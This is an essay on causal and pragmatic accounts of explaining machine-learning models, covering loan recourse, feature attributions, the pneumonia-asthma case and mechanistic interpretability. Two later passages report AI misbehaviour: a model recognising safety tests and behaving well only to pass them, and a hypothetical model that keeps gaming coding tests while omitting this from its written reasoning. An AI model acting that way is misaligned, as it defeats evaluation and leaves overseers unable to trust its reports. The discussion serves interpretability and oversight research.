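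Harding and colleagues also assume that the speaker knows the actual causal situation perfectly. Choosing the most useful message is little help if the speaker is mistaken about the causes. A loan officer could know the causes perfectly with the simple rule above, but not with a large network. Chockler and Halpern say that computing their explanations exactly is intractable, so existing tools for image classifiers rank the pixels and build an approximate explanation from the ranking. These tools also ignore any causal connections between pixels. In the doctoral thesis *Explaining Black Box Algorithms* (2021), Watson demands that explanations be "causal, pragmatic, and severely tested" and complains that most methods don't even estimate how often they are wrong.

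If Sara asks whether a better-paid job would get her the loan, the loan officer needs both the bank's model and a causal model of her finances to answer.

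## Explanations meant to guide action

Karimi and colleagues use a simple lending rule to show how much difference a causal model of an applicant's finances makes. The bank grants a loan if

salary + 5 × savings ≥ 225,000

Suppose Sara earns 75,000 a year and has 25,000 in savings. Her total is 200,000, so the bank refuses her. To be approved by changing only one number, she would need either a salary of 100,000 or savings of 30,000. A counterfactual explanation would give her one of these targets.

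In the example, though, people save 30% of their salary. Sara's savings then follow the equation

savings = 0.3 × salary + 2,500

where 2,500 stands for everything else that affects how much she has. A raise of 1,000 adds 300 to her savings, which count five times, so her total goes up by 2,500. She is 25,000 short, and a raise of 10,000 is enough.

| What Sara does | Salary | Savings | Total | Result |
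|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75,000 | 25,000 | 200,000 | Refused |
| Earns more, savings stay constant | 100,000 | 25,000 | 225,000 | Approved |
| Saves more, salary stays constant | 75,000 | 30,000 | 225,000 | Approved |
| Earns more and saves 30% of the raise | 85,000 | 28,000 | 225,000 | Approved |
| Earns more and spends the whole raise | 85,000 | 25,000 | 210,000 | Refused |
| Takes a better-paid job in an expensive city and uses up some savings | 100,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 | Refused |

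If the bank tells Sara to earn 100,000, it is asking for a raise of 25,000 when 10,000 would be enough. The advice fails completely if she follows it by moving to the expensive city. Karimi and colleagues give a similar example about farmers who want a better rice harvest. A model might predict a higher yield if their field were at a higher altitude and everything else stayed the same. But moving uphill also lowers the temperature, by about 1°C for every 100 metres, so the model may predict no improvement for the new field.

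If changing one feature affects others, a person who acts on a counterfactual explanation may not end up with the input it describes. To be sure of getting that input, they generally have to hold the other features in place, which can be expensive or impossible.

Karimi and colleagues therefore search for the action that takes the least effort instead of the nearest input. For each possible action, they use the structural equations to work out how all the person's features would change, and then run the bank's model on the result. They tried this on German credit records. The model rated one 32-year-old man as a risky customer, and the nearest input with a better rating differed only in making him six years older. The action that took the least effort was to wait one year and borrow 800 less, which took 42% less effort by their measure. For 50 such people, following the counterfactual explanations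 took on average 39% more effort than the best action with one type of model and 65% more with another.

The action that takes the least effort can't take more than the alternatives, so the experiment only measures how much effort people would save if the causal model is right. Karimi and colleagues took the causal graph as given and fitted its equations by linear regression.

The search also needs a realistic description of what people can do. Nobody can set their own credit score, although it may improve when their salary or savings rise. A new job can change both a person's income and their length of employment. If a relative gives Sara 5,000, she will presumably keep saving part of her salary, so the gift adds a term to her savings equation rather than replacing it.

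### Warning people what to leave alone

Beckers (2022) argues in *Causal Explanations and XAI* that someone needs a causal model of the world if they will act on an explanation of a model's output, but not if they only want to know why the model gave it. Suppose everyone with more than a million in savings rents a safety deposit box at the bank. All applicants with a box then get loans, and a model that predicts the bank's decisions could learn to predict approval for anyone with a box. Beckers points out that advising an applicant to rent a box would be absurd.

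Advising a loan applicant to rent a box is absurd because the bank decides by its lending rule, which ignores boxes. If the bank let the predictive model make the decisions, renting a box would work, even though it wouldn't make anyone a better borrower. Whether advice is good therefore depends on whether the action is meant to change a model's output or the actual outcome that the model predicts.

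Even advice based on the right causal model can mislead. Suppose a loan applicant earns 50,000 and started with a deposit of 25,000. Saving 30% of his income brings his savings to 40,000 and his total to 250,000, so the bank could truthfully tell him that his income and initial deposit are enough to get the loan. He may then conclude that he doesn't need such high savings and spend 20,000 of them, which lowers his total to 150,000. The bank would then refuse him, and Beckers thinks he would be right to be upset.

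Beckers's solution is for an explanation meant to guide action to also list the variables the person must not interfere with. Sara should hear that a salary of 85,000 would have been enough, provided she lets her savings build up as before. Not interfering with savings is different from keeping them constant. To keep them at 25,000 after a raise, she would have to spend the extra money, and the bank would refuse her again.

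Many methods for recommending actions assume that no feature affects another. Beckers proves that under this assumption, explanations that account for knock-on effects are equivalent to explanations that ignore them. Sara therefore cannot learn from such methods that the advice depends on what happens to her savings.

The causal account is strongest for explanations meant to guide action. A salary of 85,000 won't get Sara the loan if she spends the raise, however well the bank adapts its explanation to her interests and vocabulary. A defender of the pragmatic account can agree, because Sara's purpose is to act, and to act successfully she needs to know what her actions will change. But the bank can't learn what those effects are from the pragmatic account.

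Beckers assumes perfect knowledge of the causal model and acknowledges that such models are hard to obtain. The bank might not need one, however. If it told Sara the lending rule, she could work out every row of the table herself. Someone has to know how her salary affects her savings, but she probably knows better than the bank whether she would save part of a raise. If the lending rule were more complicated, the bank could let her try different figures on an online form.

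### Which feature gets the credit

People also use feature attributions to decide what to do, and the scores depend on the question being asked. Suppose a model refuses every applicant who lives in a certain suburb and approves everyone else. Half of all applicants live there. All of them belong to an ethnic minority, and none of the other applicants do. The application form asks about both suburb and ethnicity, but the model uses only the suburb.

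If a refusal counts as 1 and an approval as 0, the average output is 0.5 and the output for an applicant from the suburb is 1, so Shapley values divide the difference of 0.5 between the two features. The split depends on whether one fills in the unrevealed features by conditioning (inferring them from the revealed ones) or by intervening on the inputs (drawing them from the whole population regardless of the revealed ones).

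| What has been revealed | Expected output when conditioning | Expected output when intervening |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Suburb | 1 | 1 |
| Ethnicity | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With conditioning, whichever feature comes first gets the whole 0.5, because knowing either one reveals the other. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature 0.25. With intervention, ethnicity never changes the expected output, so the suburb gets 0.5 and ethnicity gets 0.

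Janzing and colleagues consider conditioning a mistake because of cases like this. An applicant looking for an error on her form needs the scores of 0.5 and 0, because correcting the entry for her ethnicity wouldn't help.

A regulator investigating discrimination might find the other scores more useful, because the refusals all fall on one ethnic group and a score of 0 for ethnicity could suggest that there is nothing to investigate. Chen and colleagues think the right choice depends on the application. They note that conditioning can reveal when a model implicitly depends on a sensitive feature that its designers left out, but that there are other ways to find this out, such as checking which features correlate with the sensitive one.

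*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes an objection to intervening raised by Aas, Jullum and Løland, who were interested in risk management. Intervening evaluates the model on combinations of feature values that never occur in the data, such as a member of the minority who lives outside the suburb. This is not a problem for the simple model here, but with a more complicated model, closely correlated features can get implausibly large scores.

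Even the scores from intervening on inputs are a poor guide to what Sara should do, because they describe changes to the numbers on her form. In the data that Karimi and colleagues simulated for the lending rule, the average salary is 100,000 and the average savings are 30,000. Sara's salary is 25,000 below average and her savings are 5,000 below. The rule multiplies savings by five, so each feature accounts for 25,000 of the 50,000 gap between her total and the average, and the two get equal scores. But if Sara's salary rose to the average, her savings would grow too and her total would increase by 62,500, while raising her savings to the average would add only 25,000.

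Chen and colleagues' loan experiment has the same limitation, because they treated the features as if changing one never affected another. The experiment is good evidence about which features affect the model's output, but much weaker evidence about what an applicant should do.

### Attributing the outcome itself

If Sara cares about avoiding default as well as about the bank's decision, she needs to know what affects her ability to repay. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, point out that a model's inputs always cause its prediction but rarely cause the outcome it predicts. Shmueli and colleagues give the example of a job applicant whom a model would have recommended for an interview if her CV had mentioned Python and AI. Adding those words might get her the interview without improving her programming skills.

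Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, present a method for attributing the outcome in the world instead of a model's output. For each feature X_i, they want to know

τ_i = (E[Y | do(X_i = +1)] − E[Y | do(X_i = −1)]) / σ_Y

The features are standardized, so 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The formula compares the average outcome Y if someone set the feature to 1 with the average outcome if they set it to −1. Dividing by σ_Y, the standard deviation of Y, makes effects on different outcomes comparable.

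These effects can differ greatly from a feature's usefulness for prediction. Suppose that salary affects repayment only by increasing savings. Adding salary to a model that already includes savings won't improve its predictions, so an ordinary attribution method may give salary a low score, although a higher salary would help people repay. Conversely, calls from debt collectors are an excellent sign that someone has defaulted, but blocking the calls wouldn't repay the loan.

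Flaxman and colleagues trained a neural network, FADO, to estimate these effects from data alone. Its training data were artificial datasets generated from random structural causal models. They knew the models' equations, so they could calculate the true effects. Given a new table of data, FADO returns an estimate for every feature at once.

They tested FADO on new artificial datasets and compared it with Shapley values and with LiNGAM, an older method that infers a causal graph from data. The table gives the correlation between each method's scores and the true effects, for datasets with five features.

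| Type of data | FADO | LiNGAM | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, with noise that isn't bell-shaped | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Linear, with bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Polynomial | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| With hidden common causes | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.48 |

Because the correlations for Shapley values are low, someone who treats the values as a list of things to change will often change the wrong thing. Shapley values are meant to explain predictions, and the low correlations aren't evidence that they do this badly.

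FADO's impressive scores came from tests on the same kinds of artificial data it was trained on, and its results on real data were mixed. Across 124 randomised trials, its estimates of the treatment effect correlated with the trials' results at 0.85, compared with 0.96 for a method designed for that task. Another test used data from a retailer that had sent a marketing email to randomly chosen customers and recorded who visited its website. Flaxman and colleagues added a column that was a noisy copy of the outcome. Altering that column couldn't have made anyone visit the site, but FADO estimated a large effect of 1.03 for it and an effect of −0.01 for the email, which was the real treatment.

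Flaxman and colleagues conclude that FADO ranks features reliably but doesn't accurately predict effect sizes. The marketing test suggests that even the ranking can be badly wrong. And since FADO estimates averages over a population, Sara couldn't use it to learn that she personally needs a raise of 10,000.

### Why the data don't settle the causes

Part of FADO's difficulty is that different causal models can fit the same data equally well. *Causal scientific explanations from machine learning* (Buijsman, 2023) describes two ways to learn a causal graph from data.

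One way to infer a causal graph from data is to connect every pair of variables and then remove a connection whenever the two variables are independent, perhaps after taking other variables into account. Some patterns of independence also reveal the direction of an arrow. For example, suppose salaries and inheritances are unrelated in the population, but both increase savings. Among people with the same savings, those with lower salaries will then tend to have inherited more. This pattern is evidence that salary and inheritance affect savings, rather than the reverse.

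Tests of independence cannot determine the direction of many arrows in a causal graph. With only two variables, a test can show that salary and savings are related but not which one affects the other. Even with perfect tests and no hidden common causes, the method may leave several possible graphs. Buijsman also cites a proof by Shah and Peters that no test of independence is valid in all situations.

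The other way is to score each candidate graph on how well it fits the data and choose the highest-scoring one. This produces a single complete graph, but none of its arrows are guaranteed to be correct. One has to assume that graphs closer to the truth get higher scores, and Buijsman reports that these methods frequently get the graph wrong.

LiNGAM can identify the graph when the relationships are linear, the noise isn't Gaussian and there are no hidden common causes, which is why it did well in the first row of the table. When the relationships are linear but the noise is Gaussian, the data generally don't determine the direction of the arrows. FADO then gives an average over the causal models that fit the data, weighted by how common they were in its training. If a feature has an effect of 1 in one model and 0 in another, and the two are equally likely, the best estimate by FADO's training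 objective is 0.5, which is wrong in both models.

If the causal model is wrong, Sara could follow the bank's advice and still be refused. If she saves only 20% of a raise, a salary of 85,000 brings her total to 220,000, and the bank refuses her. The higher target of 100,000 still works as long as her savings don't fall. Karimi's 2026 theorems make the true causal model the standard for explanations, but a bank that doesn't have it must choose between a target that may be higher than necessary and one that may be too low. It could give Sara both figures and explain the assumptions behind each.

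Experiments can often settle questions that observational data leave open. A lender could randomly offer some customers a savings bonus and see whether those customers repay more often. In medicine, though, it is usually unethical to withhold care from patients just to see what happens.

### The pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective

In the mid-1990s, researchers in the United States wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, they had a 0.86 chance of ranking a patient who died as riskier than one who survived, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted features.

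Another team member had trained a less accurate system that produced readable rules. One of its rules was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Tal (2023) recounts in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* that conversations with physicians revealed the likely reason. Doctors knew that pneumonia was especially dangerous for people with asthma and often sent them straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they were less likely to die than other patients.

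The rule was therefore true of the patients in the records, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to send home would have endangered people with asthma. The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers knew how to correct that fault, but they couldn't see what else the networks had learned, so they chose logistic regression.

According to *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023), the model estimated how likely patients were to survive with the usual hospital care, but its users wanted to know how likely those patients were to survive at home. In Pearl's notation, the model estimated P(death | asthma), and the hospital needed P(death | asthma, do(sent home)). The original researchers had explicitly assumed that the two probabilities would be similar for low-risk patients.

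Tal describes the target slightly differently, as the risk of death if all patients received the same care, and adds that doctors may need to compare outcomes under several treatments. Deciding whether to admit someone requires such a comparison. A patient who is likely to die both at home and in hospital is at high risk but may gain little from admission, while someone with asthma may be at low risk in hospital but at high risk at home.

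Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a type of model that adds up a separate score for each feature and for a few pairs of features. A doctor can view each score as a graph. They trained the model on the records of 9,847 patients and tested it on another 4,352. It was slightly more accurate than the other methods they tried, and it too gave patients with asthma a lower risk, but this time people could see the error on the graph and correct it.

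The case partly supports the causal account, because the fault was a confusion about causes that more accurate predictions of who died in hospital wouldn't have removed. But the causes that mattered were in the hospital, not in the model. Anyone who read the graph could learn that asthma had lowered a patient's score. That is a true belief about what caused the output, so it would satisfy Baron, but a doctor who knew only that would still have sent the patient home. The physician deciding whether to use the coma model at a new hospital also lacked knowledge of causes outside the model.

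Defenders of the pragmatic account can point out that nobody had a structural causal model of pneumonia care, and that the researchers had only a readable rule and an audience with the right domain knowledge. Someone who knew nothing about intensive care might have accepted the rule or invented a biological reason for it. Caruana and colleagues take a similar view of a second model, which predicts whether patients will soon return to hospital. They say it isn't causal and leave experts to infer the reasons behind its patterns.

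Whether the asthma pattern is a fault depends on what the model is for. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, describes the unedited model as good for health insurers but in need of repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to predict how many customers will die given the care they actually get, and customers with asthma do die less often.

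Correcting the model is harder than noticing the problem. In *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), researchers working with a physician edited the model so that asthma made no difference to a patient's predicted risk. They called this change conservative, since one could argue that the risk should be higher than average. The clinicians knew that the original score was too low, but not what it should be. They couldn't learn this from the records either, because the patients in them had received hospital care.

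Clinicians can also miss misleading patterns. The newer model predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier and more aggressive treatment. The researchers in the 1990s hadn't noticed either pattern. The asthma rule stood out because it contradicted what doctors believed, and a misleading pattern that agreed with their beliefs would be much harder to catch.

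## Explaining what happens inside a neural network

Caruana and colleagues could see the asthma pattern because their model came with a graph for each feature. Neural networks have no such graphs. When a network processes an input, each of its units produces a number, called an activation, which feeds into the next layer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use the activations and weights to try to work out what algorithm a network has learned.

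People who study networks in this way have a big advantage over people who study pneumonia or household savings. Doctors can't send patients with asthma home to see whether they die, but anyone with access to a network can set any activation to any value and run the same input again. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) calls networks "completely closed and controlled systems" because no variable is hidden from the researcher.

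The difficulty is making sense of so much detail. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare the researcher to a physicist who can measure and move every atom at will. Such a physicist might still not understand the weather. They define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that are:

- model-level, so that they concern the network itself and not the software around it, which may add prompts or tools;
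- ontic, so that they refer to things that really exist in the network, not to convenient fictions;
- causal-mechanistic, so that they trace the steps from cause to effect without gaps, instead of citing a correlation or a purpose;
- falsifiable, so that some possible test could show them to be wrong.

This definition excludes most surrogate models, which imitate a network's outputs without describing anything inside it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want the intermediate steps of an explanation to match the network's activations at each layer. This is a stricter kind of faithfulness than matching its outputs.

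Even so, they accept that the best explanation depends on who wants it and why. Someone who wants to guarantee that a system is safe needs more precision than someone who wants to steer it roughly. The definition therefore requires an explanation to give causes, but the amount of detail depends on the person's purpose.

### Testing an algorithm by swapping activations

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated system. Roughly, changing a variable in the algorithm must have the same effect as changing the matching part of the system.

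Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. One hypothesis is that the network first adds x and y, holds the result at some location L, and then adds z. To test this, a researcher runs the network on (4, 5, 6) and copies the activations at L. The researcher then runs it on (1, 2, 3), but replaces the activations at L with the copied ones. If L holds x + y, the network should now add 9 and 3 and return 12 instead of 6. This is an interchange intervention. The hypothesis passes if, for every pair of inputs a and a′,

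C(a, with S taken from a′) = N(a, with L taken from a′)

where C is the algorithm, N is the network and S is the algorithm's variable for x + y.

The test has to cover every pair of inputs because a single swap can be misleading. Each number in (4, 5, 6) is 3 more than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3), so the swap gives 12 whichever two numbers the network adds first. Copying from (4, 7, 9) instead would give a different total for each possibility.

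| What L holds | Output after copying from (4, 5, 6) | Output after copying from (4, 7, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 9 + 3 = 12 | 11 + 3 = 14 |
| x + z | 10 + 2 = 12 | 13 + 2 = 15 |
| y + z | 11 + 1 = 12 | 16 + 1 = 17 |

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) treats these three orders as separate hypotheses about how GPT-2 small, an early language model, adds numbers after being trained to do so. All three orders always give the right sum, so nobody could tell them apart without interventions.

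Geiger and colleagues also tried the method on a difficult test of logic, in which a network must judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A network based on the language model BERT got 88% right, and an older type of network got 46%. They swapped activations and found that the BERT network partly followed the algorithm that had generated the correct answers, but they found no sign that the older network did.

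### Three claims about sentiment

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers often publish stronger claims about a network than their evidence supports. It sorts claims by Pearl's three levels: association, intervention and counterfactuals.

In one example, researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise positive and negative texts from the activations at a language model's twelfth layer. The probe is right 92% of the time on new texts. This shows that the activations contain information about sentiment, but not that the model uses that information.

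Networks can contain information they hardly use. Joshi and colleagues describe a probe that identified parts of speech from BERT's activations with more than 97% accuracy. Other researchers then removed the information such probes relied on, and BERT predicted words almost as well as before.

To show that sentiment at this layer affects the output, the researchers have to change the activations. If they shift the activations towards those of negative film reviews and the model then gives lower ratings on average, they have found a way to control the ratings. But other parts of the network might have the same effect, and the shift might fail on political speeches. The shift might also change more than sentiment. If most of the negative reviews were of horror films, it could make the model treat every film as a horror film.

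The average effect of altering sentiment doesn't show whether the model's output would have changed for one particular review, since altering it might lower most ratings but leave that review's rating the same.

| Claim | Evidence for it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| One can read sentiment off the layer | A probe works on new texts | Whether the model uses it |
| Altering sentiment changes the output | Ratings fall on average after a shift | Whether other parts matter too, and whether the effect holds for other texts |
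| Altering sentiment would have changed this output | An account of what would have happened in this run | What would happen with other texts |

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without additional supervision, because they require a model of what stays the same when one thing changes. This seems too pessimistic for claims about particular activations. If the researchers have the review and the network, they can replace those activations and run the network on the review again, keeping any random choices the same. Unlike Sara's finances, the result doesn't depend on unknown outside influences.

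The objection is stronger when the claim is about sentiment itself. Many different changes to the activations could make the probe classify the review as negative, and they could lead to different ratings. We therefore can't say what rating the model would have given if it had represented the review as negative until we specify which change we mean.

### How often published claims go further than the evidence

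Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of 186 claims in 50 papers on model internals, published between 2021 and 2026. They compared the level of evidence each paper's method could provide with the level its wording suggested. "Predicts" counted as association and "mediates" as intervention. "Encodes", "represents" and "the circuit" counted as the highest level.

In 53.5% of the 185 claims that could be scored, the wording might suggest a stronger causal claim than the method supported (95% confidence interval about 44% to 63%). The gap was one level in 41.1% of claims and two levels in 12.4%. The rate was similar in abstracts (53.3%) and elsewhere (52.9%), so lack of space in abstracts doesn't seem to be the reason. Papers that searched for circuits, the parts of a network responsible for some behaviour, had an average rate of 64%, compared with 35% for applied papers.

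These figures depend heavily on how readers interpret the words. Many researchers use "encodes" to mean only that a probe can extract the information. The study also scored "may encode" at the same level as "encodes", because it measured what a reader might conclude, not what the writers believed. When Joshi and colleagues reclassified 12 claims whose gap came only from conventional wording, the rate fell to 47.0%. The highest level also combines different kinds of claim. "The circuit" suggests that no other circuit would do, which isn't what Pearl means by a counterfactual.

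The scoring is uncertain too. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 made the initial classifications under human oversight, and 84% of the 43 claims checked against the original papers needed no correction. When the same model repeated the work through an automated procedure, it classified only 41.9% of claims as having a gap. Agreement among seven language models about the level of the wording was only moderate, below the threshold that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance.

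The study is therefore reasonable evidence that the field's vocabulary is loose, but it can't establish an exact rate. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing it as evidence that the findings themselves are untrustworthy.

### Judging methods by what they achieve

In late 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2025) propose that researchers start from a real goal, such as making advanced AI safe, and choose a "proxy task" that gives measurable feedback. Success on the task should be evidence of progress towards the goal.

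Their main example is work by Anthropic on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of bad behaviour in the company's existing safety tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. Researchers found a pattern of activations associated with recognising a test and subtracted it while the model ran, and the rate rose to about 8%. This made the tests informative again, even though the researchers didn't know how most of the model worked.

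Nanda and colleagues also draw on their own disappointing work with sparse autoencoders, which took up much of their 2024. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses a layer's activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned set. The hope was that people could recognise what each feature stood for. For months, the team measured how closely these combinations reproduced the original activations, but learned little about whether the method was useful. They learned more when they tested the prediction that classifiers built on these features would work better on unfamiliar data, and found it mostly false.

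They say that complete reverse-engineering still looks far out of reach, but they don't call it worthless. They also acknowledge that their proposal is broader than mechanistic interpretability.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task matters only if it carries over to new cases, and that this depends on why the method succeeded. If two accounts of a network predict the same success on the proxy task but different results elsewhere, we can't use that success to predict the other results. To know when a method will stop working, we need evidence that rules out the alternative accounts. They cite the failure of sparse autoencoders on unfamiliar data as a case where the training data hadn't determined which features would carry over.

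The same failure also supports Nanda and colleagues, who learned of it from a proxy task and not from a causal theory. Joshi and colleagues can reply that the theory makes such failures predictable, but the prediction still needs testing. Their reply works better against the Claude example. Treating the 8% as what the model would do outside a test requires the causal assumption that subtracting the pattern removed its recognition of tests and changed little else. The rise from 0% to 8% doesn't prove that assumption.

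The two sides are closer than their slogans suggest. Joshi and colleagues accept that different tasks need different amounts of causal detail. Sorting texts into positive and negative requires only a way to separate the two groups, while editing one fact in a model requires finding the particular features that encode it.

### Many explanations that pass the same test

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues investigated whether the field's usual tests single out one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several algorithms can do this. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1. Another checks whether the first input is 1 without the second, or the second without the first.

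The network was so small that the researchers could enumerate its circuits. For each circuit, they removed everything else in the network and checked whether the circuit alone still computed XOR. Eighty-five circuits did so perfectly. On average, each of these had about 536 possible interpretations of its units as logical steps, for a total of more than 45,000.

They also started from two candidate algorithms and tested them with interchange interventions. They found 159 ways to match the algorithms to parts of the network with a perfect score, including some for each algorithm. So even interventions that always had the predicted effect didn't determine which algorithm the network used or where it was.

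The problem got worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the number found by starting from algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one such match to an algorithm. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the numbers, but only up to about four tasks. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

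These networks are still tiny compared with language models. The explanations also don't all conflict. Two circuits can each be enough to produce the same output, just as two arsonists can each be enough to burn down a forest. Both claims are then true, but it is wrong to call either one "the circuit". When a network perfectly matches two different algorithms, the explanations are harder to reconcile because the algorithms go through different steps.

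Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network has a single ideal explanation. They could be right even if current tests can't identify that explanation. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. A new kind of intervention might likewise distinguish between explanations that now seem equally good.

Méloux and colleagues point out that someone with a practical goal may not need a unique explanation. If all the candidate explanations give the same prediction for a planned change to the network, an engineer can use any of them. The choice matters when their predictions differ for a case that nobody has tested.

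### When the translation does the work

Larger networks may spread a variable over many units. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) therefore searches for new coordinates that make the variable easier to isolate, much like rotating the axes of a graph. The method swaps the variable's value in the new coordinates and then translates the result back into activations.

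*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, if this translation can be as complicated as one likes, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task. The main ones are that every layer preserves all the information about the input, and that suitable activations at any layer can produce any output.

This is roughly because the activations identify the input exactly. A complicated enough translation can therefore look up what the algorithm would do with that input and select activations that lead to the same answer. The swap then has the predicted effect only because the translation contains the algorithm.

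Proponents of causal abstraction wanted to avoid this kind of result. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a general statement of the theory, warns against "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with a model's internal workings. The theory allows such stories unless the translation is limited.

Sutter and colleagues showed that the problem also arises in practice. They used the Pythia family of language models and sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The correct next word is "Juana". They tested an algorithm that determines the order in which the names appear and then uses that order to choose a name.

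With flexible translations, interchange interventions had the predicted effect 100% of the time in models with random weights, which hadn't learned anything. The largest model tested began to get the task right only after about 3,000 steps of training, but a sufficiently flexible translation worked almost perfectly throughout training. The scores of simple translations, of the kind Geiger, Wu and colleagues used, rose roughly in line with the model's performance and came close to perfect only once it had finished training.

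One remedy is to allow only simple translations, but this assumes that networks store information in a simple way, and there is evidence that they don't always. Another is to test the match on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained a translation on some names and tested it on others, it failed. Yet their flexible translations had worked on new sentences with familiar names, so the test has to include cases that differ enough from the training cases.

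An explanation can therefore pass every intervention in a causal test and still not describe how the network works. The definition of causal abstraction also doesn't settle how simple the translation must be or which new cases it must cover, so someone has to decide. A person's purpose can help with the choice of cases, because an explanation should at least hold for the inputs that person will encounter.

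### Reasoning that a model writes down

Many language models write out their reasoning before answering. Reading this text isn't mechanistic interpretability by Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition, because it concerns the behaviour of the whole system and not the network's internal steps. The text can still look like a complete explanation, and it is much easier to read than activations.

The written reasoning is usually one of the causes of the answer, since the model processes it as input while producing the rest of its text. But other influences may never appear in it, so a reader can follow the reasoning, find it convincing and still be wrong about why the model gave that answer. Baron's distinction between understanding something and feeling that one understands it applies here too.

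Suppose developers penalise a model for taking shortcuts, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem, and apply the penalty to its written reasoning too. Training could then make the model take fewer shortcuts, or take just as many and stop mentioning them. The written reasoning would look better in both cases, so someone who read only that text couldn't tell which had happened.

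One reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning is that the model can learn to leave out an admission while keeping the behaviour. The bank managers who blamed Sara's savings to keep her calm had a similar incentive.

Unfaithful reasoning can still be useful, depending on what the reader wants from it. A pupil can learn to solve an equation from a correct written solution, even if the model reached its answer in another way. But someone checking whether the model took a shortcut needs the text to show what the model did.

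## How the audience changes what counts as an explanation

The pupil and the person checking for shortcuts need different things from the same text, and most machine learning systems have more than two kinds of reader. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) sorts the people around a system into six roles. Zednik's *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) adopts these roles and identifies the question people in each one typically ask. The questions come from David Marr's account of explanation in cognitive science, which separates what a system does, why it does it, how it does it, and where in the hardware the steps happen.

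| Role | In the loan case | Typical question | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creators | Developers at the bank or a supplier | How? Where? | Which internal variables turn the inputs into a score |
| Operators | Staff who enter the form | What? | What to enter and what comes out |
| Executors | Senior staff who decide on loans | Why? | Whether a score of 0.794 means a high risk |
| Decision-subjects | Sara | Why? | Which facts about her counted |
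| Data-subjects | Past borrowers in the training records | Why? | Which of their personal data the system represents |
| Examiners | A regulator or ombudsman | Why? | Whether the model treats a foreign birthplace as a sign of risk |

For Zednik, answering a "why" question about a model means connecting its behaviour to some regularity in the world, which one often finds by examining the world instead of the model. In a well-known but probably apocryphal story, a neural network learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones in photographs. The friendly tanks had all been photographed on sunny days and the enemy tanks under cloud, and the network had learned to distinguish the weather. A commander who saw that the important pixels were in the sky would know not to rely on the network, without inspecting its weights.

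Creators have to look inside the system because they want to change how it works. Zednik's example is a study by Bau and colleagues of networks that generate pictures of churches. The researchers found groups of units that responded to trees, and when they switched those units off, the trees disappeared from the pictures. They removed unwanted textures the same way.

A defender of the causal account can accept most of the table, since people in different roles may be asking about different causes. Tomsett and colleagues define an explanation as information about "the cause and reason" for an output. They bring in the audience when they define interpretability as how far a person gains that information and can use it. But some entries in the table don't look like causes. An executor who learns that 0.794 is a high score has learned how to read the output but not what produced it. One could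 say this belongs in a user manual and isn't an explanation, though the executor can't do the job without it.

A person's role is only a rough guide to what explanation they need. If a clerk mistyped Sara's income, she needs to know which entries affected her score, but Zednik treats that as mainly an operator's concern. Tomsett and colleagues had trouble deciding who the executor is when a doctor uses a diagnostic system, because the doctor recommends a treatment and is responsible for it, but the patient decides whether to have it. Two people in the same role can also know very different things, a complication that Zednik mentions and sets aside.

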